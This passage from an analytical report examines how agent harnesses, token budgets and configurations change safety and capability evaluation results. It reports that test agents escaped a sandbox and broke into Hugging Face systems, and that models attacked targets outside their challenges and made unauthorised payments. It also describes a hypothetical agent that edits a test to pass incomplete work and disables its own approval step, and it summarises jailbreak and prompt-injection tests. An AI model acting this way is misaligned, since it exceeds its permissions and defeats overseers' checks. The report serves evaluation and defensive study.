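| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

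Only four of these twelve comparisons pass the equivalence test: ReAct on the first three benchmarks, and the multi-agent harness on XSTest/OR-Bench. The multi-agent harness still passes overall because a large loss on BBQ roughly cancels its gains elsewhere.

That BBQ loss is mostly excess caution. Accuracy falls from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contains the answer, but rises slightly when the right response is that it doesn't. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions caused the loss. Gringras ran four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. Neutral wording never changed a model's BBQ accuracy by more than 4 points, while stern instructions to look for bias lowered it by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2).

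Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused far fewer harmless prompts on XSTest/OR-Bench, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe prompts also fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The averages also hide differences between models, most clearly on sycophancy. Map-reduce barely changes the pooled rate of non-sycophantic answers (33.8% to 34.2%), but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 49.0% to 32.2% and raises Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

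One possible reason is how each model splits up the question. When Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, it resisted agreeing in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Such mentions appeared in half of its questions but only a quarter of Llama 4's. This exploratory analysis shows only an association, so the cause could be something else.

A bare-model test identifies the safest model here better than it predicts scores. Among the five models with data on all four benchmarks, Opus has the highest overall rate in all four conditions. But its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 11.8 points with direct access to 1.8 in map-reduce, and the ranking of the other four changes. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, so Opus's lead needs independent confirmation. The map-reduce loss doesn't depend on Opus, since it is still 5.6 points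 when Opus is excluded.

Gringras also asks whether one combined safety score per model would be reliable. He calculates a generalizability coefficient, G, which estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores would remain if the testers had used other harnesses and benchmarks of the same kind, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The result is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. The calculation includes only five models, so a wide interval is expected.

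A low G is a good reason not to base a deployment decision on one combined score. It is much weaker evidence against bare-model tests, because the largest source of unreliability is that models rank differently on different benchmarks. This suggests that a model's bias score is a poor guide to its sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether a bare-model bias score predicts bias in a harness.

### How map-reduce changes the question

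A BBQ question might have three options: Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". In map-reduce, the first call receives the question and options and writes the sub-questions. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, which may not indicate that "not answerable" is an acceptable reply. The reducer receives the original question and options, but also answers from workers that were not given the options.

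Gringras traced the text passing through 150 map-reduce runs, some of them on questions without options. Option markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

He then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. This recovered 91% of the map-reduce loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The exact shares are uncertain (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). The new prompt also included an instruction to consider the options, which could have helped by itself.

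Much of this "safety loss" comes from changing the test, so it's poor evidence that the harness made the models more prejudiced or less truthful. It could still be a problem for a product, because a harness that drops the answer options could just as easily drop a condition in a customer's request.

The format of a question affects scores even without a harness. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. These are the percentages of safe answers, or of correct answers for MMLU, a general knowledge test.

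| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

A program reads the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judges the open-ended answers, so these gaps reflect differences in both format and scoring. The model that looks safest can also change between versions. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beats Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions but loses by 60.0% to 75.0% on open-ended ones.

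Map-reduce lowers scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA even though it gives its workers open-ended questions, and models score higher on both benchmarks when the questions are open-ended. Removing the options therefore can't be harmful in itself. The scores more likely drop because the reducer has to match the workers' free-form answers to options the workers weren't given.

Scoring alone can also produce an apparent harness effect. In a side test of existing agent frameworks, Gringras's program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Some frameworks gave long answers beginning with "I" and others gave a single letter, so the bug widened the gap between two of them from 15 points to 48. He also found that classifying refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

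Figures from older versions of the study still circulate. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 post about the work, gives a G of 0.000 and a format gap of 16.2 points on BBQ. The October revision puts that gap at 4.8 points.

### Three proposed reforms

Gringras wants three new requirements for testing before deployment. One would have developers report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. This would take little effort and fix a real problem with published scores. It wouldn't help with tests like HarnessRisk, which evaluate what an agent did and have no answer options to remove.

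Another would have developers test any model intended for agents both directly and in at least one harness that breaks up the question, as map-reduce does. This is a reasonable stress test, but the result depends heavily on the harness's design. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has its own map-reduce chain in which the workers also see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's, so a model could do terribly on the stress test and lose almost nothing in a real product.

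The last is the most useful for agents. Auditors would check what share of the safety-critical instructions reaches the worker calls at the end of the chain. They could do this from logs for any harness that delegates work. The evidence for this check is indirect, because the text that went missing in Gringras's traces was the answer options, while words from the system prompt reached every worker. An instruction can also reach a worker and have no effect, so the check can find one kind of failure but can't show that an agent is safe.

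### Answering questions and taking actions

HarnessRisk found a 42-point difference between two configurations of one model, while two of Gringras's harnesses stayed within 2 points of direct access. Both results can be right, because Gringras's models only answer questions. They have no permissions to exceed, no memory that lasts beyond the question, and no way to send a file to the wrong person, and no attacker has planted instructions in what they read. Gringras mainly varies orchestration and context, two of the eight harness components in the first section.

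Even the ReAct harness was often close to a bare-model test. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and it called the model a second time only if the model used one of them. The model did so in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with the relevant data. In the other three-quarters, it answered in a single call with some extra instructions, so it isn't surprising that the score hardly changed. Gringras accepts that the result may not extend to products that retrieve outside information.

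The joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes comes closer to real work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office, support and booking tasks with no attacker. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that the agent's employer is considering suing the other company, which only colleagues should see. A model might identify the remark as confidential and still attach the whole file. The testers saw agents whose actions didn't match what they claimed.

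Earlier joint exercises had shown that testers can get different results from the same model. In one, described in the February post, American, British and Singaporean testers got different scores on a set of maths problems and traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports an exercise by a wider network of institutes that focused more on how to test agents than on the models' scores.

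For the leakage test, the two institutes tested the same three unnamed models with the same criteria and judge, but each used its own harness and tool environment. They ran every task ten times per model. A run was a "complete success" if it met every correctness and safety criterion, and "fully safe" if it met every safety criterion that applied. All figures below are percentages of runs.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Complete success, Singapore's runs | Complete success, Korea's runs | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs |
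|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 | 36.5 | 38.0 |

The two institutes' results differ most for model B on Singapore's tasks, where the complete success rate was 58.3% at one institute and 35.0% at the other. Nearly all of this gap comes from correctness, since B was fully safe in almost every run at both. The fully safe rates never differ by more than 7.5 points between the institutes, and model B performed best on both sets of tasks at both.

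This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a safety result in a similar harness, but some of the Korean safety rates rest on fewer chances to fail. Baek and colleagues left out a safety criterion when the agent never reached the step it covers, since an agent can't, for example, leak data in an email it never sends. This happened for at most 3.0% of criteria in Singapore's runs but for 4.6% to 19.1% in Korea's. The two harnesses were also alike in design, and neither institute ran a bare-model test. The results therefore support reusing a safety rate between simple agent loops, but not applying one from a bare-model question set to an agent.

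### When to carry a result over

The developer of the research agent can reasonably reuse the model's published score for social bias if the claim is about the wording of the agent's answers and the harness passes the user's whole request to every call that shapes those answers. The developer can check the logs to confirm that the harness does this. The harness also shouldn't add its own instructions about bias, since a request to check for bias lowered some models' scores by over 20 points. And the published test should resemble how people use the agent, so for a research agent it should ask open-ended questions.

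Even then, the evidence is about averages over several models, and the developer has only one. In the multi-agent harness, which passed the equivalence test overall, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8. A short comparison with and without the harness is therefore worth running. A couple of hundred questions are enough to detect a loss as big as Opus's in map-reduce, where its safe answers on 200 questions fell from 189 to 157. Showing that the difference is under 2 points takes many more. In Gringras's paired comparisons, about 15% of answers switched between safe and unsafe. At that rate, even if equal numbers switched each way, the developer would need about 1,000 questions for a 90% interval to stay within 2 points of zero.

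The developer shouldn't use a bare-model result to support claims about what the agent does, such as whether it obeys instructions hidden in a web page, opens records it doesn't need or sends notes to the wrong person. The bare model had no chance to do any of these things in the test. The developer also shouldn't rely on a bare-model result when the harness hands parts of the job to other agents, unless someone has checked what those agents receive. A bad bare-model score doesn't prove that the agent will act badly, since the harness's permissions may still block the action.

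## Which configuration to test for which claim

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that fixes bugs in its customers' software. The agent uses a frontier model through the provider's API, and the company's harness gives it a shell, a test runner and a copy of the customer's code. The sandbox blocks internet access except to one package registry, and a developer must approve each change before it reaches the main branch.

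A tester could run the agent in its deployed configuration, exactly as customers do. The tester could also build the strongest agent that a capable user could make from the same model, with more tools, better memory and a much larger budget. Or the tester could put the model and several competitors into one shared harness and compare their scores.

Which configuration to test depends on who is asking. A customer who wants to know whether the agent will leak passwords needs a test of the deployed configuration. A government that wants to know whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's network needs a test of the strongest configuration, because the attacker won't be using a bug-fixing product with an approval step. A buyer who wants to know which model is better needs to compare them in a shared configuration. Using one person's test to answer another's question can mislead in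 either direction. The product may look harmless only because its harness is limited, and the strongest agent may do things no customer will ever see.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook, written for outside evaluators, sorts most evaluation claims into capability, comparison and safeguards, and recommends a harness for each.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
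| Capability: the system can do tasks of a certain type when the setup draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | The harness and tools, how the testers drew out the performance, the budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claim |
| Comparison: one system beats another under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, the cost and the known limitations |
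| Safeguards: the protections hold against a stated attack | Whatever setup produces the strongest credible attack by the attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, and the attacker's harness and budget |

The meaning of "credible" in this table depends on the user. Anyone making a capability claim has to specify which user they assume, because a well-funded hacking group can build things that a lone amateur can't.

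The playbook's example for comparisons is METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR runs models through the same tasks and scoring with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it moved its tests to new software, it reported the change and tested models again, so that differences between scores would reflect the systems rather than the change in software.

A safeguard test needs protections that match the deployed ones and the strongest possible attack. In a test of GPT-5.5, red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets a model past its protections on many different requests. They then used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. OpenAI argues that testing with simpler prompts could have missed how severe the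 attack becomes. It also warns that giving the attacker too large a budget can make the risk look worse than it is.

The number of attempts is part of that budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that hid instructions in outside content. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who gets only one attempt would succeed less often, and one who can plant text in hundreds of software packages might succeed more often.

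OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least a baseline run of its models in Codex, and suggests the open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. OpenAI has an interest in both recommendations because it makes Codex and trains models to work in it.

The interest matters more when models are compared. If Codex brings out the best in an OpenAI model, a dangerous-capability test is less likely to miss something the model can do, but the same advantage would distort a ranking against another company's model. Using a fixed set of harnesses from several vendors, which the playbook allows, would reduce this distortion.

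### How budgets change a capability result

The budget is easy to overlook because it often appears as one setting among many. According to OpenAI, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in one of AISI's cyber evaluations improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The playbook doesn't specify whether 59% is a relative gain or percentage points. It is also the largest gain, so the typical gain may be much smaller.

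AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows the same pattern across more tests, with frontier models run at a range of token budgets. The agents solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On public software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. The two follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had been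 capped at 10 million, every model would have failed it, and the results would not have shown any difference between them.

The token budget can also change how quickly models seem to be improving. AISI estimates the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best recent models on its narrow cyber tasks, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

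More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

A successful run shows that a system can do at least that much with that harness and budget, but a failed run is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do. To claim that the model behind our coding agent can't carry out a long intrusion, a tester would have to raise the budget until the score stopped rising, then argue that a better harness wouldn't raise it further. In OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction to keep important context over a long job, so the score can stop rising because the harness is losing information.

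The playbook recommends reporting the expected cost per success, because a low success rate might reassure readers who picture only one attempt. If a hypothetical agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $2,000 on average. That is a small expense for a criminal group that expects to earn $200,000 from a success.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions used with a human baseline. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

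The Standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every provider, and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests and compacts long conversations. These are the scores at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
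| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but this hardly matters because the gap is still 35.9 points at maximum effort in both harnesses. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $17,300 against $26,100, so a bigger budget doesn't explain its better score.

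Across reasoning effort settings, Astra's scores range over 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested only in the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, although it needs very little when its earlier reasoning is preserved.

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and its Provider Adapter harness to show what a model can do with the context management its provider designed for it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. Astra wrote maze solvers and other tools for each game. The human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

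News coverage mixed the questions up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread widely was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's own launch story published it without a caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra leads by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the published gap appeared because Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness.

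OpenAI had already complained about its earlier model's low scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

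The complaint has some merit. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning may hurt their performance more than it would hurt the performance of a model that learned to rely on visible notes.

OpenAI goes further and recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use OpenAI's production settings. This is good advice for estimating what Sol can do in Codex, but weaker for comparing Sol with a competitor, unless the competitor also gets the settings its own developer would choose. That would be a comparison between systems, and the playbook says that evaluators should label it as one. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score and mark the harness.

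Neither score is enough for the company with the coding agent to decide which model to buy. Its own harness is the best shared harness for comparing the models, because the chosen model will run in it.

### How often an agent misbehaves unprompted

The playbook leaves out propensity, meaning how often a system does something harmful that nobody asked for. In a footnote, OpenAI says more work is needed on how harnesses affect propensity tests, since a harness that supports longer jobs may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

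The harness for a capability claim doesn't suit a claim about how often an agent behaves badly on ordinary jobs. A tester who works hard to produce bad behaviour can show that it's possible, but not how common it is. Running the deployed configuration on ordinary jobs and counting the cases can estimate the rate, but it can miss bad behaviour that occurs in other configurations. The most serious known case, in July 2026, happened in a configuration that no customer was running.

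OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes internal tests of whether models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to their tasks. Because the tests were meant to measure maximum capability, OpenAI had switched off its production filters for dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked the production system prompt and the "auto-review" step, in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

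The research setup also gave the agents unusual reasons to misbehave. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Some agents had far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's products allow, and the rate at which agents joined the message board varied with reasoning effort.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned task. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this rate can be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than with the lighter, generic prompts the company uses for research models.

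The figure is good evidence that a misbehaviour rate measured in a research harness may be far from the rate in a product. Likewise, a low rate in the product would have been weak evidence of how the configuration that attacked Hugging Face would behave.

The ratio is much less useful as an estimate of how safe the product is, because the report omits the two rates behind it and the number of runs. A hundredfold drop could leave one bad run in 200 (from 50% to 0.5%) or one in 10,000 (from 1% to 0.01%). The lower rate would take far more testing to confirm. Even showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 runs without a failure.

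It is also unclear which product OpenAI tested. One passage of the report attributes the fall to the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, and another to the Codex harness and system prompt. OpenAI may have tested both, but the report doesn't say so. Both passages say the propensity "can" drop this much, so the figure may come from the most favourable comparison. The harness and the prompt changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

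The developer was also measuring its own product, and it published the result after an incident from which it wanted to distinguish that product. Gertler and colleagues similarly say that the result is specific to one evaluation and is not a general safety multiplier.

Other results for Astra suggest that a few words of instruction could account for a large part of such a fall. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

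That is a 30-fold drop with the same harness. The estimate depends on only two remaining failures, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 7-fold to 120-fold. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently against real targets.

A second experiment in the system card shows why no single multiplier is enough. OpenAI tested four models in workplace applications and gave them deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without the default "confirmation policy", which tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval. These are the percentages of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data.

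| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy more than halved the rate for each of the older models but hardly changed Astra's. Assuming that Astra improved as much as Sol would be a mistake, even though the same company made both models and tested them on the same tasks.

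The test without the policy is still useful because it makes differences between models easier to see. The same is true of a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. That test placed tempting targets near very difficult hacking tasks and ran without production safeguards. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Suppose a production harness reduced Sol's attack rate 100-fold. A tester would then need about 540 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack, compared with four in the stripped-down research configuration. The research configuration is therefore better for finding out that Sol has this tendency, but only the production configuration can show how often customers would encounter it.

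The system card also includes something close to a propensity test of a deployed configuration. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce a new final turn in the production Codex harness, with a language model simulating tool replies. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). Signs of test awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the results more informative about its internal use than about customers' use. An equivalent test for a customer's agent would replay that customer's own past jobs.

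### When someone else supplies the harness

The main objection to testing only deployed configurations is that people can use the model outside them. A customer of our coding agent must work within its sandbox and approval step. But anyone with an account at the model provider can call the same model through the API and write a harness with neither. If the provider releases the weights, users can also run the model without its filters and train it further.

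How people access a model determines which protections they can remove. In the product, all the protections stay in place unless someone finds a way around them. API access removes the product's system prompt, sandbox and permissions, but the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters remain. With open weights, a determined user can remove every protection outside the model and change some of what the model has learned.

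Different users can also get different versions of a model under the same name. TNW (2026) reports that the released version of Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, but that OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests, so a refusal rate measured on one version doesn't apply to the other.

Even the protections that remain may work differently in a new harness. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* gives more details of Lasso's comparison of Claude Agent SDK and deepagents. The models were the attackers, so their success rates measure how well they attacked other applications, not how well they resisted attack. All requests passed through the same gateway and content filter. On four tasks, the filter blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none from Claude Agent SDK. The harnesses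 format requests differently, which seems to have been enough to change what the filter caught. A provider that tests its filter only with its own harness could easily miss this difference.

Changing the harness doesn't always make an attacker stronger. Kimi K2.6's very low success rate in Claude Agent SDK mostly reflects poor compatibility between the model and the harness. The SDK uses Anthropic's protocol, so other companies' models needed a translation layer. With that layer, Kimi's attacks lasted an average of one turn, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. Treating the low rate as evidence that Kimi is a weak attacker would be dangerous, because a real attacker would use the harness that works.

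One reply to the objection is that we need both kinds of test because they serve different readers. The model's developer, or a regulator deciding whether its release is acceptable, would read a worst-case test of the model. The company that sells the coding agent, and its customers, would read a test of the configuration they use. This would also divide the costs sensibly, since the developer could run the expensive worst-case test once per model version and each company would test only its own product.

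I think this is mostly right, but "worst-case test of the model" suggests that a test can leave out the harness. The worst case that testers find depends on the harness and budget they put together. In September 2026, treating Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 as its ceiling would have underestimated the agent by 37 points, even though the higher-scoring harness was available the same day. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, and people can keep building better harnesses for years. Testers should therefore specify the configuration behind a worst-case result as carefully as they would for a product test, and decisions based on that result should leave a margin for harnesses that don't exist yet.

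Testing the strongest credible agent can sometimes replace testing the product, but only for capability. If the strongest agent can't write a working exploit, the coding agent very probably can't either, so the company needn't repeat that test. The company still has to test the product for resistance to hidden instructions and for unprompted misbehaviour, because a product can introduce new ways to fail. For example, the strongest hacking agent may have no long-term memory for an attacker to poison, while the coding agent may keep one for every customer. A safe result from the product never shows that the model is safe when people use it through an API account or run it from open weights.

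The readers of the two results overlap more than the reply suggests. A hospital that buys the coding agent may also be the target of someone else's agent built on the same model, so it has reason to read both results.

### Matching the tests to one coding agent

Most rows in the table below concern the coding agent from the start of this section or the model inside it. The last row applies only if the provider releases the weights. Each conclusion covers only the versions the testers ran.

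| Claim | Access route | Configuration to test | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resists instructions hidden in a customer's code or packages | Product | The deployed configuration, against attackers who adapt and have a stated number of attempts | Attacks of this kind succeeded at this rate within this budget |
| The agent rarely exceeds its task unprompted | Product | The deployed configuration on many ordinary jobs, with real tools or realistic copies | It exceeded its task at this rate on jobs like these; the rate doesn't apply to a bare API account |
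| A new model would make the agent better or safer | Product | Old and new models in the company's own harness, with the same tasks and budget | The new model is better or worse in this product |
| One model is better at coding than another | API | A fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, with equal budgets | The models rank this way in these harnesses |
| The provider's filters stop people from producing exploits | API, with the user's own harness | The model with its live filters, reached through the attacker's best harness | The filters held or failed against an attacker with these resources |
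| The model can't carry out a long network intrusion | API or vetted access | The strongest credible harness, with filters off and rising budgets, in a secure test environment | If it succeeds, it can do at least this much; if it fails and the curve has flattened, nobody has shown the ability with these harnesses |
| Releasing the weights won't give attackers a serious new ability | Open weights | The strongest credible harness without filters, including versions with further training to remove refusals | The testers found no such ability at this level of effort; later harnesses may still reveal one |

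## What a report on one configuration should contain

Suppose the company with the coding agent reports only that attacks succeeded in 6% of runs. A customer who has connected two extra tools and turned off an approval step can't tell whether the figure applies to their setup, and an auditor can't repeat the test. Between March and October 2026, researchers and OpenAI proposed at least six formats for supplying the missing details. The formats overlap less than their names suggest, because some describe a release (a version of the agent that a developer ships), some a run (one job from start to finish), and some a score (a number calculated from many runs).

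Zhang and colleagues' Harness Card describes a release, specifically the harness behind one benchmark submission. It lists minimum disclosures for each of seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. HarnessCard, a separate template, also describes a harness once, at publication. Gertler and colleagues call HarnessCard the closest antecedent of their own specification, which covers both releases and runs.

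The card described in *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) preserves what the agent did during a run, what the environment returned and the rule that turned that record into a score. OpenAI's playbook ends with a list of details that should accompany a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published scores from many places and shows readers what information is missing from each.

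| Format | Describes | Model and harness | Permissions and sandbox | Tasks, budget and scoring | Changes during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness Card, Zhang and colleagues | A release, as used for one benchmark submission | Tools, context rules, agent loop and checks; no field for the model | Sandbox under "execution", permissions under "governance" | Step limits, timeouts and the program that starts the evaluation | None |
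| HarnessCard | A release, once, at publication | The harness's configuration | One governance field for both | Not covered in Gertler and colleagues' account of it | None |
| Specification, Gertler and colleagues | A release and each of its runs | Exact versions of both, a model for each role, and the eight components | Two separate fields | Time and resource limits, and the outcome; the rest goes in the evaluation report | Every material change, with who requested and authorised it |
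| List, OpenAI | A score | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | No separate entries | The claim, task content, budget, elicitation and validity checks | None |
| Rollout Cards, Masters and colleagues | A run, and the rule that scored it | General run data and a model version for each event | No set fields, but users can add them | The task, the scoring rule and what the rule leaves out | A log with the actor, old value and new value |
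| Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | A score | A standardised model name and, for agent tests, the harness | Not in the minimum for agent tests | Benchmark details, sampling settings, evaluation plan and limits, and who reported the score | Not in the minimum for agent tests |

A safety report needs to combine parts of several formats. The release fields describe what the agent may do but not how it behaves under attack. A score shows how an agent behaved, but customers also need the release fields to judge whether that agent resembles theirs.

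A format can also include the right field but allow an uninformative entry. Zhang and colleagues fill in their own card for the fullest harness in their experiment. The execution entry is precise, with 50 steps and a 120-second limit on each, but the permissions entry is "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", which doesn't identify any permitted tool. That entry is enough for comparing scores on software repairs, but someone assessing safety needs the list of permitted tools.

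### The five records of a release and its runs

Gertler and colleagues want developers to record what they ship, what may change, the state at the start of a run, the changes during the run and the state at its end.

When the company ships a version, it records the exact harness version, the model in each role and the settings of each component. It also declares which parts may change. For example, customers may edit the instruction file and connect tools, but they may not change the rule that a developer must approve changes to the main branch. The declaration must state who can authorise a change and what prevents prohibited changes.

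When a customer starts a job, the harness saves a copy or fingerprint of the configuration on the customer's machine, which differs from the release record if the customer has added an instruction file or picked another model. During the job, the harness adds an entry for each material change, defined in this specification as a change to any component, the model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. The entry gives the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it, how long it was in force and whether anyone reversed it. The closing record contains the final configuration, the outcome and the files kept as evidence.

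The record of changes matters most for agents that can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker checks. The release record shows none of these edits. Comparing the starting and final states would reveal the three differences, but not their order or that the agent made them.

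Gertler and colleagues compiled an illustrative entry for Claude Code from its public documentation. They could fill in the release fields but found no built-in output for the three run records. Claude Code's file differences, session logs and permission events allow only a partial reconstruction of what changed.

The specification doesn't require a record of every model output or tool call, which keeps it small. Without those records, it can't replace a Rollout Card for anyone who wants to rescore the runs.

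### How the scoring rule changes the result

Two testers can publish different scores for the same runs if they treat crashes differently. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation, and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. This is a serious omission for a safety test, because an agent that crashes early can't leak anything. Suppose that out of 600 runs, 36 end in a successful attack and 60 others crash. The attack success rate is 6.0% if the tester counts the crashes as safe and 6.7% if the tester excludes them.

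A similar choice affects the comparison between two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that used the same version of GPT-4o in different harnesses. One harness produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other produced none for 4. Their scores differ by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if each score leaves them out.

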